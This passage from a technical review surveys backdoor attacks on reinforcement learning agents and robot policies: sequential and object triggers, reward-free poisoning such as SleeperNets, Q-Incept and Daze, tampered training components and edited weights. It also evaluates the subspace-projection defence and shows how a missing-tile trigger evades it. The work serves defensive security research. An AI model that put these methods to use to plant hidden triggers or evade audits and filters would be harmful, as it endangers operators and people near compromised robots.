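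The agent needs enough memory to recognise the sequence. An Atari agent that receives four frames at a time can respond to a pattern within those frames, but not to one that lasts a minute. Longer triggers need a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. A defender can therefore infer an upper limit on the trigger's length from the network's design.

Some sequential triggers are more demanding tests than others. BehaviorGuard evaluates its defence on a patch that moves from corner to corner, but each frame still contains a foreign block that a single-frame detector might flag. The queue in the example above contains no such block.

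### An opponent's behaviour

In *BACKDOORL*, the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a short time, and the attacker never alters the victim's observations. The attack is tested in four two-player games between simulated walking robots. The victim has a recurrent network, so it can remember the trigger and keep losing after the opponent starts moving again.

This persistence breaks the assumption that the trigger and the bad behaviour appear together. By the time the victim plays badly, its current observation may be normal, so a filter that cleans each observation as it arrives would have nothing left to remove.

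The victim's win rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, but it did not always lose more often:

| Game | Wins, no trigger | Wins, trigger | Losses, no trigger | Losses, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 45.0% | 73.8% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 20.8% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 50.1% | 83.0% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 34.4% |

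In the two-legged version of Run to Goal, a race to opposite finish lines, the victim lost much less often with the trigger, so the text's claim that losses rose by 4 to 33 points does not hold for this game. The attacker prevented the victim from winning but usually did not win either, and 69% of games ended in a tie.

The experiment also lacks the control that Kiourti and colleagues used for the patch. Its baseline is a match between two normal agents, so it does not show how an agent without a backdoor would perform against an opponent that stands still. *Adversarial Policies* had already shown that strange behaviour can defeat such agents. The results for longer triggers make it less likely that strange behaviour alone explains the losses here. In the four-legged race, the victim won only 5% of games when its opponent stood still for 100 steps, which should have made winning easier for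 an agent without a backdoor.

The researchers then tried to remove the backdoor by training the victim on 1,000 normal games. Its win rate under the trigger improved by 7 to 15 points in three of the four environments and fell by 5 in the other. Further training made almost no difference. They suggest that the trigger rarely appears in normal games, so the agent has no chance to unlearn its response. Other researchers have since developed ways to search for opponent actions that activate a backdoor.

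### Printed patches on a real robot

An attacker using a printed patch loses the control over exact pixels that the corner patch allows, because the printed patch's appearance changes with distance, angle and light. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, the TurtleBot3 robot also uses LiDAR, which the attacker cannot influence. The network therefore receives the same patch with different distance readings each time, and the backdoor has to work with all of them.

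The attack, DGBA, deals with this by training the agent on many varied patches. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, produces patches that differ in appearance, and the researchers also change their brightness, contrast and size and cover parts of them. After training the agent entirely in simulation, the researchers printed a patch and put it on the floor along the robot's route. At the network's input resolution, the patch measures 16 by 16 pixels. It covers 3.6% of the image, about 28 times the area of the Atari patch.

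With a policy trained by PPO, the robot carried out the attacker's behaviour in 83.5% of trials with the patch and reached its goal in 89.1% of trials without it. A robot without the backdoor reached its goal in 91.1%. With TRPO, a related training algorithm, attack success was 76.3%. Replacing the family of patches with a single fixed one reduced attack success under PPO to 43.4%. The main text does not give the number of trials, and there is no figure for how a robot without the backdoor reacts to the patch.

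The same researchers also tested three earlier attacks on the robot. Under PPO, they reported success rates of 34.5% for the corner patch method, 57.0% for BadRL and 21.3% for SleeperNets, an attack from 2024. The researchers have a competing attack, but their results are plausible because all three earlier attacks came from simulations in which the attacker controls the whole observation.

A defence that reconstructs one exact pattern may not find a trigger that comes in many versions. But the patch is larger than the Atari one and still foreign to the scene, so a filter for unfamiliar images might work well. The paper does not test any defence.

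The attacker also needs more power than the paper assumes. In the paper's description, the attacker can only add triggers to a small share of the training data. But the method also updates the policy directly towards the attacker's behaviour, which would require the control over training that an outside training company has.

### Ordinary objects in newer robot policies

Many newer robots use a *vision-language-action* policy, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Related agents use a vision-language model to plan a task from camera images. Attacks from 2025 and 2026 on these systems mostly use ordinary objects as visual triggers, though some still use pixel blocks.

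*BadVLA (2025)* uses both blocks and objects as triggers. Its blocks cover 1%, 5% or 10% of the image, so even the smallest covers nearly eight times as much of the image as the Atari patch does. Larger blocks worked better, but their position hardly mattered. Objects such as a red mug also activated the backdoor consistently.

*BEAT (2025)* uses objects in the agent's surroundings as triggers. When the object comes into view, the agent switches to a multi-step plan that the attacker has chosen. An object's appearance changes with angle and lighting, which makes it hard to plant as a reliable trigger, so the researchers trained the agent on matching inputs with and without the object. The attack succeeded up to 80% of the time, and the backdoor also worked when the object was in places not seen in training.

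*AttackVLA (2025)* uses cups, wine bottles and popcorn containers as triggers. Visual triggers achieved the attacker's exact goal in 46.2% of cases on average, compared with 66.7% for triggers in the written instruction and 58.4% for the two combined. *FlowHijack (2026)* argues instead that these policies respond more weakly to subtle changes in wording than to images. The two papers attack different policies with different triggers, so both may be right. FlowHijack's triggers are either extra objects in the background or a particular state of an object already in the scene.

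*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) includes an attack whose trigger combines a particular starting pose of the robot with a faint pattern over the whole image, rather than using a block or an object. Training teaches the policy to behave normally when only one of the two is present, so a defender who tests the camera and the pose separately would miss the backdoor.

Attacks on driving systems also use objects as triggers. *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes BadVLMDriver, a 2024 attack in which an item such as a roadside sign misleads a car that relies on a vision-language model.

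A red mug in a kitchen is in-distribution in the stronger sense, because it can turn up without any attacker. This makes the backdoor easy to activate but also easy to discover by accident. To avoid accidental discovery, an attacker has to choose an object that is plausible in the scene but uncommon, like the lava cross.

Results from these systems only partly carry over to reinforcement learning. For instance, the attack with the starting pose plants its backdoor while the policy learns to copy demonstrations, so there are no rewards for the attacker to change or the defender to inspect. But the triggers could appear in front of any agent with a camera.

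### Whether unusual triggers are harder to plant or activate

One argument for testing a defence only on the corner patch is that the alternatives are too difficult for a real attacker. The evidence on planting them partly supports this. In Randomized LavaWorld, only 13.4% of runs learned the backdoor. Li and colleagues tested an in-distribution attack for comparison. With PPO, its success rate ranged from 95.7% in CartPole, a simple balancing task, to 0.03% in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. The method of Kiourti and colleagues reached 69% in BipedalWalker. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival attack and may not have tuned the others as carefully, but a rate of 0.03% means the agent almost never learned the backdoor.

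Unusual triggers can also require much more poisoning. Ashcraft and colleagues put the trigger in two of every ten grid-world training environments, and DGBA altered 5% of training steps, whereas the corner patch needed 0.025%. These triggers may not have needed that much poisoning, since Ashcraft and colleagues say their method was probably inefficient. BadRL even needed less poisoning than the patch, and almost every run in Modified Safety Gymnasium learned its backdoor.

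The difficulty also matters less to some attackers. A company that trains the agent can repeat the training until it succeeds and deliver only the successful agent. At a success rate of 13.4% per run, that takes between seven and eight attempts on average. The reply is somewhat convincing for an attacker who supplies the environment. That attacker may get only one attempt, in a training run that the customer controls, and would find it hard to hide a trigger in a fifth of the episodes.

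The reply is much weaker for activation. The corner patch works on nearly every triggered step because the researcher edits the agent's input directly, which few real attackers could do. An attacker only has to play against the victim to activate the opponent's trigger in *BACKDOORL*, or put a mug on a table to activate a mug trigger. On the TurtleBot3, where nobody could edit the input, the corner patch method dropped to 34.5%, while a trigger designed for the real world reached 83.5%.

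The success rates can't be compared directly, because Kiourti and colleagues counted steps and the robot researchers counted whole trials. But even the 46% success rate for visual triggers in AttackVLA would be a serious failure rate for a robot working near people, and an attacker who can leave an object in place gets more than one chance. A success rate below 100% is therefore a poor reason to leave such triggers out of a test.

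There is less evidence about arrangements of objects as triggers outside the simulator. Ashcraft and colleagues argue that an attacker can activate these triggers more easily than foreign patterns, but all four of their environments are simulated "toy problems", as they describe them. They leave open for future work whether such backdoors would still function on a real machine.

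## The same patch planted without abnormal rewards

An attacker can keep the corner patch but plant the backdoor in a different way. Researchers published several new methods between 2024 and 2026, and in their Atari experiments the trigger was still a small set of fixed pixels. The trained agent may react to the patch just as the 2019 agents did, but a defender who looks for traces of the 2019 attack, such as abnormal rewards in the training log, may find none.

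### When a fixed bonus is too small

In the original attack, the altered rewards follow a fixed rule. When the patch is present, the target action earns +1 and any other action earns −1. But the agent learns to maximise its return, which also includes everything that happens afterwards. Let V_target be the value of the situation that the target action leads to, and V_best the value of the situation that the best other action leads to. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent compares

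```
target action:       1 + 0.99 × V_target
best other action:  −1 + 0.99 × V_best
```

The target action is better only if 0.99 × (V_best − V_target) is less than 2, so the future value lost must be less than about 2.02.

Suppose the target action sends a car off the road, so that the value of the situation that follows is 3 instead of 8. The target action is then worth 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and the other action is worth −1 + 0.99 × 8 = 6.92, so the agent learns to ignore the patch. To reverse this, the attacker would have to raise both the bonus and the penalty above 2.475.

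Raising the rewards can spoil the agent's ordinary play. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal by a short route or by a long one with more chances to meet the trigger and collect the bonus. If the bonus equals the reward for arriving and the discount factor is 0.99, the long route becomes the better choice once the trigger appears on more than 1% of steps. A larger bonus lowers that threshold. The original attack used a rate of only 0.025%, so the example shows only that a fixed bonus can fail.

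Their experiments show the same conflict. In Car Racing, a fixed bonus of 5 gave an attack success rate of 18.1%, and the agent kept 96.2% of its clean return. Doubling the bonus raised the attack success rate to 73.0%, but the agent kept only 26.6% of its clean return, so a customer would have rejected it.

Large bonuses are also easy to notice. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024 preprint, ICML 2025) describes a one-line check that flags any reward outside the environment's normal range. In Qbert that range is 0 to 1, and without limits the older attacks produced rewards between −5 and +6. The check has no false positives if the defender knows the true range. Many training programs also clip rewards to a narrow interval, which would cut the 2.475 in the car example to 1 and make the attack fail.

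Both measures require a defender who can see the rewards, and they work only if applied after the point where the attacker makes the change.

### Rewards that adjust to the situation

SleeperNets avoids the conflict by making the altered reward depend on what happens next. The attacker waits until an episode is over, estimates how much return followed each step, and subtracts that amount from the reward on triggered steps so that later rewards cancel out. In the car example, the target action would be worth 1 and every other action 0, however bad the crash. The attacker also corrects the reward on the step before, which keeps the value of ordinary situations unchanged, so the agent still learns its task.

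The attack succeeded on 100% of triggered steps in all six environments, which included two Atari games, a driving task and a simulated Bitcoin trader. The agents kept at least 96.5% of their clean return. Results were averaged over three training runs per environment. On the image tasks, the trigger was a 6 by 6 checkerboard at the top of the picture. Rathbun and colleagues also ran the weak targeted version of the 2019 attack for comparison. It reached 98 to 100% in the two Atari games but only 57.2% in Highway Merge, where a car must make room for another joining the road, so success in Atari was a poor guide to success elsewhere.

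The attacker needs access to the machine that runs training, to edit the stored episodes before the agent learns from them. A defender who inspects a sample of the training data is unlikely to find the edits. In Breakout, the attack succeeded while altering only one step in 100,000, so a random sample of 10,000 steps would contain no altered step about nine times out of ten.

Checking the rewards is still worthwhile. In the car example, the altered rewards would be −1.97 for the target action and −7.92 for the other, both outside a range of −1 to 1. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards can grow without limit and that a defender who scans for outliers may find them.

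### Normal rewards and false actions

The inception attack, called Q-Incept, keeps every reward within the range seen so far and falsifies the record of what the agent did. The attacker picks steps where the agent chose a good action, stamps the patch on the stored observation, and replaces the stored action with the target action. If the car went straight and stayed on the road, the record now shows that it saw the patch, turned right and did well. The loss of 5 in the calculation disappears, because the record credits the target action with the best action's future rewards. An ordinary reward is then enough to make the agent prefer the target action.

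The attacker has the same access as in SleeperNets. Rathbun and colleagues compared three attacks with all rewards kept within the normal range, using five training runs for each result. The table gives attack success at the higher of the two poisoning rates they tried. In CAGE-2, the agent has to defend a simulated computer network.

| Environment | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | 2019 attack |
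|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Qbert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Safety Car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Limiting the rewards greatly weakened the older attacks in most environments but had no effect in Breakout. The target action there was to do nothing, which a player can often do for several steps without harm, so little value is lost and a bonus within the normal range is enough. Breakout is also the game in which defences are most often tested against the patch. A defender who clips rewards would still see the 2019 attack succeed if they tested only in Breakout, but might conclude that clipping solves the problem if they tested only in Frogger.

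Some of the lower figures are unstable. SleeperNets' attack success in Frogger was 45.9% when 0.1% of steps were altered and zero when 0.3% were, and its result in Qbert has a standard deviation of 39 points. Q-Incept's result in Highway Merge seems to reflect how well the attacker can judge which actions are good. Attack success there rose from 61.6% to 93.4% with a value function trained in advance.

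A reward audit doesn't help against this attack, because every reward is one the environment could have given. Inspecting individual records doesn't help much either, unless the inspector spots the patch itself. Comparing the training data with a separate log of the actions the environment carried out might reveal the attack, because Q-Incept changed the stored action on roughly half of the steps it altered, and on about 87% of them by the end of training in CAGE-2. This would only work if the attacker can't tamper with the log. The attack also slows training, because it trains a network of its own. Training on Qbert ran at 730 steps per second, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets on the same computer.

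### A simulator that never touches the reward

Many simulators take an action and return the next observation, while the customer's code computes the reward. Someone who supplies only the simulator can neither read nor change rewards, which rules out all the attacks above. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (February 2026) show in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that such a supplier can still plant a backdoor, using an attack they call Daze.

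The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to an observation. If the agent responds with the target action, play continues as normal. If it responds with anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for a few steps. Random actions are nearly always worse than a trained agent's, so the agent's return falls and it learns to take the target action. The customer's code calculates every reward correctly from what happened, but the customer wrongly assumes that the simulator carries out the actions the agent chose.

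In four Atari games, with a 6 by 6 corner checkerboard as the trigger, Daze succeeded on 97.6 to 99.9% of triggered steps. The trigger appeared on 0.3% of training steps, and random actions took up at most another 0.23%. The three older attacks, which had full control over rewards, reached 88 to 100%. In three simulated robot tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as joint forces, Daze reached 92 to 99%, compared with 20 to 66% for the 2019 attack and 0 to 8% for SleeperNets. Those tasks used an artificial on-off signal as the trigger rather than a patch. Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt the older attacks to continuous actions and suggest that better adaptations may exist, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

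They then moved two agents from the simulator to real robots. With the trigger in view, one drove into another robot at a crossing, and the other turned sharply and dropped the ball it was carrying. Their evidence is pictures, videos and velocity readings, and they gave no success rate on hardware. They believed these were the first backdoors to work on real robots, although *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* had reported its TurtleBot3 results the month before.

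Fewer checks work against Daze than against attacks that edit stored data. Auditing the rewards reveals nothing, and a defence that compares suspicious observations with clean ones has no reliable clean set, because both come from the same simulator. Retraining in that simulator would plant the backdoor again. An inspector who notices odd frames or unexpected movements may mistake them for domain randomisation, a common practice in which a simulator's appearance and physics are varied so that the agent copes better with the real world.

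Rathbun and colleagues recommend checking the simulator's code, and therefore advise customers to use open-source or in-house simulators. They add that code inspection can fail. Replaying recorded actions in an independent simulator might also expose the steps on which the original simulator executed a different action from the one recorded.

### Tampered components and edited weights

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks on the software and files that customers download. The first, TrojanentRL, is built into the rollout buffer, the part of a training program that stores observations, actions and rewards until the agent learns from them. The attacker only needs to get a tampered version of the buffer into the customer's code. The tampered buffer responds to a white patch in the corner of the picture and alters the stored data.

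According to the abstract, this backdoor "survives full model retraining". The argument is that a customer who retrains will reuse the same component, which then corrupts the new agent. That is plausible, but it assumes something about what customers do, and the paper reports no retraining experiment. A customer who replaced the component first would get an agent without the backdoor. TrojanentRL still alters rewards, so a check on the data leaving the buffer might catch it. Its attack success was above 96% in three of six Atari games but only 23 to 31% in the other three, including Breakout.

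The second attack, InfrectroRL, starts after a normal training run has finished. The attacker changes a few of the network's weights so that one neuron in each layer forms part of a path that stays inactive until the trigger appears and then forces the target action. This takes minutes and requires no training data. Across the six games, the attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Without the trigger, the agent kept 94% to 100% of its original performance in four games, but only 85% in Qbert and 87% in Seaquest. A customer who had the original agent's scores might notice that loss.

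Auditing the training run cannot reveal this attack, and repairs that work on a backdoor planted during training may also fail against it. Vyas and colleagues applied two such repairs, BIRD and SHINE, to agents with either the 2019 backdoor or InfrectroRL. The figures are average returns with the repair in place.

| Defence | Backdoor | Pong | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHINE | 2019 attack | 20.9 | 330.0 | 545.0 |
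| SHINE | InfrectroRL | −20.4 | 5.0 | 190.0 |
| BIRD | 2019 attack | 20.0 | 275.0 | 548.0 |
| BIRD | InfrectroRL | −19.9 | 16.9 | 263.5 |

Both attacks use fixed pixels as the trigger, so the gap is the most direct evidence that a defence can pass one patch test and fail another. That evidence comes from the attack's inventors, who had no incentive to make either defence perform as well as it could, and SHINE has proved hard to reproduce. But they got both defences to work against the 2019 attack, so a simple mistake in running them is less likely.

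A customer can detect an edited file by comparing it with a trustworthy copy from the original developer, if one exists. The edit may also leave a trace in the weights. In the method Vyas and colleagues describe, the first neuron on the path ignores every pixel outside the trigger, which would be unusual in a normally trained network. Training a new agent from scratch would remove the backdoor, if the customer can afford it.

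### How realistic each kind of access is

SleeperNets and Q-Incept need the kind of access that is hardest for an outsider to get. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* says it often takes malware that can read and write the training machine's memory, and an intruder with that much control might find it easier to edit the finished weights. An outside training company already has this access, but its customer usually doesn't see the rewards, so the company has little reason to keep them within the normal range. Bounded rewards therefore matter mainly when the customer runs and monitors training on a machine that someone else can reach, such as a rented server.

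Tampering with downloads is more realistic. Vyas and colleagues cite real cases, including torchtriton, a malicious package that reached users of the PyTorch machine learning library by taking the name of a genuine one, and a flaw in how Hugging Face handled renamed accounts that could have let attackers take over old names. None of these cases involved a backdoored agent, but they show that the delivery route works. An attacker using InfrectroRL needs little else, since public repositories already offer trained agents to copy and upload again.

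A malicious simulator is plausible too, because robotics developers routinely train in simulators that other people wrote. But the attacker has to build one that people want to use and hide the extra code from anyone who reads it. This seems easier with a closed or specialised product than with a popular open-source one.

The least demanding attack needs no access to the customer's code, data or rewards. *Fox in the Henhouse*, a 2026 ICML paper, assumes only that the customer downloads a ready-made agent and trains its own agent against it. The downloaded agent plants the backdoor through its behaviour during training. Attack success peaked above 90%, and the victim's return fell by 80%. The attack corrupted 3% of the training data, about 120 times the share in the 2019 targeted attacks, so a defender who inspects the data has far more to find.

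## Defence by cleaning the observation

A defender who knows nothing about an agent's training can still control what the agent sees. In *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed a filter between the environment and the agent that removes whatever does not vary in clean play. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, this filter roughly halved the clean Breakout score. It leaves the network unchanged, so in principle its success depends on whether it can separate the trigger from the game, not on whether the attacker altered rewards, falsified actions or edited the finished weights.

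### How the filter works

An observation is a list of D numbers. In the usual Atari format, D is 28,224. Each observation is then a point in a space with 28,224 dimensions, and clean play moves through only some of the directions in that space. The method estimates those directions and discards the rest:

1. Run the suspect agent in an environment known to be free of triggers and record n observations, s_1 to s_n. To keep them independent, take one from each of n separate games.
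2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ_n = (1/n) × (s_1 s_1ᵀ + … + s_n s_nᵀ), a D by D table of how the numbers vary together. The formula assumes that the observations average zero; otherwise the defender subtracts the average first.
3. Find the matrix's eigenvectors u_1 to u_D, which are directions at right angles to one another, and its eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_D, which give the variance of clean observations along each direction. Sort them from largest to smallest.
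4. Keep the first d eigenvectors. Together they span the safe subspace, E. The discarded directions form its complement, written E⊥.
5. During use, replace each observation s with its projection, P s = u_1 (u_1 · s) + … + u_d (u_d · s), and pass that to the agent.

The defender doesn't need the network's weights or any knowledge of the trigger, but has to choose d, the number of directions the filter keeps. If d is too small, the filter removes parts of the game, and if d is too large, the filter keeps directions that a trigger could use. Bharti and colleagues chose d by looking for a sudden drop in the eigenvalues. In Breakout, they kept every direction with an eigenvalue of at least 10⁻¹⁰, which came to about 20,000 of the 28,224. With such a low threshold, the filter discards only directions in which clean play hardly varies.

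### An example in three dimensions

Suppose an observation has only three numbers: the ball's position, the paddle's position, and the brightness of a corner pixel that is always black. All are measured from their averages. Clean play produces four observations equally often:

```
( 3,  1, 0)    ( 3, −1, 0)    (−3,  1, 0)    (−3, −1, 0)
```

The average of the squares is 9 for the ball, 1 for the paddle and 0 for the corner. The products of different numbers average to zero, so the covariance matrix has 9, 1 and 0 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the three axes. The defender keeps the ball and paddle axes, and the projection sets the corner number to zero.

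An attacker can now add various triggers to the clean observation (3, 1, 0):

| Trigger | What arrives | What the agent sees after projection |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 5), along the unused axis | (3, 1, 5) | (3, 1, 0) |
| (0, 4, 0), along a used axis | (3, 5, 0) | (3, 5, 0) |
| (0, 4, 3), along both | (3, 5, 3) | (3, 5, 0) |

The projection removes the corner trigger completely but leaves the paddle trigger intact. It preserves a paddle position of 5 even though the only values in clean play are 1 and −1. This happens because the safe subspace captures only the directions used in clean play, not the range of values along them or the combinations that occur.

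The defender could remove the paddle trigger by keeping only the ball axis, but then the agent would no longer see its own paddle, in clean play or under attack.

Bharti and colleagues tested the filter on a real case of an unused axis, in the Atari game Boxing. The agent reads bytes from the game's memory instead of the screen, eight bytes at each of four time steps. The trigger writes 255 into a byte that is always zero in clean play, and the backdoored agent then walks up to its opponent and lets itself be beaten. With about two dozen clean samples, the filter restored the agent's normal performance.

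### What the theorem guarantees

In the theorem's setting, the attacker adds a trigger f to what the agent observes, while the game continues from its true state. The trigger may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it can change at every step, react to the agent's play or build up over time. The theorem therefore covers many state-dependent and sequential triggers, but the trigger must have no component in the safe subspace. In the example, the attacker could flash the corner pixel in any pattern, and the projection would remove every flash.

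The corner patch satisfies this condition if the pixels it covers never change in clean play. The stamping formula is equivalent to s' = s + m * (D − s), where m is the mask and D is the pattern. If the pixels under the mask are constant, the patch always adds the same amount along unused directions.

The guarantee also rests on several conditions that have nothing to do with the trigger's direction:

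- Without the trigger, the backdoored agent plays optimally, and the defender can collect independent samples of that play.
- The policy changes gradually. If two observations are a distance x apart, the agent's action probabilities differ by at most L × x in total.
- Clean observations rarely lie far from their average, which a constant K measures, and they stay within a fixed bound in the discarded directions.
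- The observations that arrive under attack have an average length of at most B.

Let V\* be the best possible expected return in the clean environment and V_def the return of the filtered agent under attack, with each reward between 0 and 1. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

```
V* − V_def  ≤  L / (1 − γ)² × √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D)  +  ε

provided that

n  ≥  C d B² L² K⁴ ‖Σ‖² (D + log(2/δ)) / (g² (1 − γ)⁴ ε²)
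```

Here C is a fixed constant, Σ is the true covariance matrix, ‖Σ‖ is its largest eigenvalue, and g = λ_d − λ_{d+1} is the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one discarded.

The proof splits the loss into three parts. The first is the harm the projection does to clean play by discarding real variation, which gives the square root. The second is the error from estimating E with a limited sample, which gives ε. The third is the trigger's own effect, which is exactly zero because P(s + f) = P s + P f and P f = 0 for any trigger in E⊥. The whole defence depends on P f being zero.

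More samples reduce only ε, and halving it takes four times as many. The loss from discarded variation remains no matter how much clean play the defender collects, unless clean play has no variance in the discarded directions.

The bound is loose for long games. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, but the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. In Breakout, the filter discarded about 8,200 directions with eigenvalues below 10⁻¹⁰. If those eigenvalue estimates are right, the bound's first term is at most about 9 × L, which may be acceptable. In the abstract, the required sample size is proportional to D, but the full statement also multiplies by d. For Breakout, d × D is about 560 million, so for an ε of 10 the formula requires at least 5.6 × 10¹⁴ samples times the remaining constants, whereas the experiment used 32,768. The theorem explains why the filter can work, but the evidence that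 it works in Breakout comes from the experiment.

### The white patch and the missing tile

Bharti and colleagues tested a filter on a backdoored Breakout agent. A 6 by 6 patch in the top left of the screen made the agent stand still and quickly lose its lives. With the filter, the agent's return under the trigger rose with the number of clean samples until it matched the clean return. Each result averaged 20 games (four trials of five), which is enough to show a recovery from near zero but too few to rule out a modest loss.

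Vyas and colleagues repeated the test in 2024 with 32,768 clean samples and confirmed the result for the white patch. The filtered agent scored somewhat higher than the original agent did in clean play. Their confirmation is useful because they were criticising the method and proposing an alternative. Their paper and *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors*, a Bentham's Gaze blog post about the work, both describe the patch as 3 by 3, but the size should matter little if all the pixels involved are unused.

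They then trained another agent with the same attack but a different trigger, a single tile missing from the middle of the wall. Even with the filter, the agent's return under this trigger stayed low at every sample size and every value of d they tried, up to 28,000. They mention only a minor improvement above 25,000 dimensions.

The three-dimensional example shows why. In ordinary play, the ball keeps knocking out bricks, so the pixels of each brick switch between coloured and black. The change from "brick present" to "brick missing" is a direction that clean play uses, like the paddle axis. Vyas and colleagues chose a missing tile surrounded by intact wall, which the game's mechanics practically rule out. A person who knows the game might find that suspicious, but the projection leaves it in place because each brick's direction is in E, and so is every combination of them.

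A smaller safe subspace would not solve the problem either, because it would also hide that brick from the agent in clean play. Hiding one brick would do little harm, but the defender does not know which brick to hide and cannot work it out from the eigenvalues.

The experiment shows that defenders cannot assume real attackers will keep their triggers out of the safe subspace. Vyas and colleagues needed no special access to put one there; they used an existing attack with a different set of pixels. This matters because Bharti and colleagues presented their work as a defence for people who download agents from untrusted sources, who cannot control which triggers an attacker uses.

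The missing-tile experiment does not refute the theorem, which does not cover triggers with P f ≠ 0. Vyas and colleagues write that the guarantees "may not hold against all realistic triggers as claimed". They are right about realistic triggers, but the original paper limits its claim to "subspace trigger based adversaries" and names this restriction as a limitation in its conclusion. The experiment also covers only one trigger in one game, and projection is only one way to clean an observation. A filter that learned which arrangements of bricks occur together might detect the missing tile.

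The assumption has nevertheless spread to work on attacks. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) splits a backdoor among several malicious agents. Its theory confines every piece of the trigger to E⊥, where this filter would remove it.

### A less favourable replication

The missing tile makes the filter fail by changing the trigger. The filter did badly even against the ordinary corner patch in the 2026 comparison by Yu and colleagues. The table gives average returns over 1,000 games.

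| Game | Clean, no filter | Clean, filter | Trigger, no filter | Trigger, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445.3 | 212.2 | 33.1 | 220.7 |
| Space Invaders | 722.2 | 281.8 | 114.1 | 428.9 |
| Seaquest | 1,662.8 | 901.5 | 141.2 | 825.1 |

The filtered agents kept only 39 to 54% of their clean return, so the filter seems to have removed much of each game from the observations. Yu and colleagues blame the "defective projection on all input states". The filter does alter every observation, but that doesn't explain why two other teams got a full recovery in the same game.

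The most likely cause is a shortage of clean data. In their comparison of running times, Yu and colleagues gave the filter ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each, or at most 20,000 observations. Consecutive frames are almost identical, and ten games show only a small fraction of the brick layouts an agent meets in a thousand. Bharti and colleagues took each of their 32,768 samples from a different game, and report that about twice as many are enough when the samples are correlated. By that rule, the filter needed about 65,000 observations and had less than a third of that.

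Too little data would also cause this kind of failure. A covariance matrix computed from n observations has at most n eigenvalues above zero, so 20,000 observations could fill a safe subspace of 20,000 dimensions only if each one added a new direction. Frames that nearly repeat each other add very little. With too few distinct frames, the filter would treat legitimate parts of the game as unused and delete them, which would lower the return whether or not the trigger is present.

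But this explanation is incomplete. The ten-episode figure comes from the timing experiment, and the paper does not state the sample size or the value of d used for the returns in the table. A shortage of data also explains the Breakout result better than the results in the other two games. If the filter had removed the patch completely, each filtered agent would score the same with the trigger as without it. With the trigger, the filtered agent scored 147 points higher in Space Invaders and 76 points lower in Seaquest. Over 1,000 games, chance would rarely produce differences of more than about 20 points, so the filter probably let some of the patch's effect through. The original paper had not tested either of these games. Repeating the comparison with 32,768 independent samples would settle the question for Breakout.

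Until someone does that, the table is good evidence that the filter performs badly with little clean data, but weak evidence that it fails with enough. The result still matters to a buyer, because collecting the data takes hours. On the graphics card that Yu and colleagues used, 1,000 undefended games took 13.75 minutes, so 32,768 games would take about seven and a half hours. The projection also slows the agent down, because each step uses a matrix with nearly 800 million entries. Playing 1,000 games with the filter took 1.29 hours, more than five times as long as without it. Vyas and colleagues report that the method ran for several days, longer than it took to train the agent.

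The data also have to be clean, because the threshold in Breakout is so low that even one sample containing the trigger could defeat the filter. If one of the 32,768 samples contained a white 6 by 6 patch, with pixel values from 0 to 1, it alone would give the patch's direction a variance of about 36 / 32,768, or 0.001. This is ten million times the threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, so the filter would keep the patch along with the normal game image. Daze, the attack through a malicious simulator, shows the trigger on 0.3% of training steps. A defender who collected samples in that simulator while it was still inserting triggers would get about a hundred stamped observations and build a filter that lets the trigger through.

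### The same assumption in a mobile network

*ORAN-DEFEND* (Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues, July 2026) applies the filter to Open RAN, a design for mobile networks that lets operators run control programs from different suppliers. Some of these programs are reinforcement learning agents that make decisions, such as how to share out radio capacity, at intervals of 10 milliseconds to a second. The filter was designed for customers like these operators, who usually cannot retrain or inspect an agent they buy.

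The agent in their experiments observes eight measurements, including data rates, error rates and signal strength, over the last 20 time steps. Each observation therefore has 160 numbers, and the filter keeps 20 directions in that 160-dimensional space. The agent can maintain or degrade the quality of service, and the backdoor makes it choose to degrade it. They planted the backdoor with versions of the 2019 attack, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept.

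Their main result is a 100% recovery of the lost return for all four. They report the same recovery with as few as eight clean samples, and also with a subspace estimated from data of which 10% contained triggers. But the test leaves the filter little to prove. To build the trigger, they took a harmful change to the measurements, removed the part of it that lay inside the safe subspace, and added only the rest:

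triggered observation = s + P⊥(change),

where P⊥ is the projection onto E⊥. The defence then projects onto E, which removes what P⊥ has kept. The result confirms that the method does what its algebra implies, and that the projection leaves enough information for the agent to do its job. It doesn't show that an attacker's trigger would have this form.

A further experiment answers that question better. Uddin and colleagues added the whole change, including the part inside the safe subspace, and measured what fraction of its length lay outside:

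η = length of P⊥(change) / length of change.

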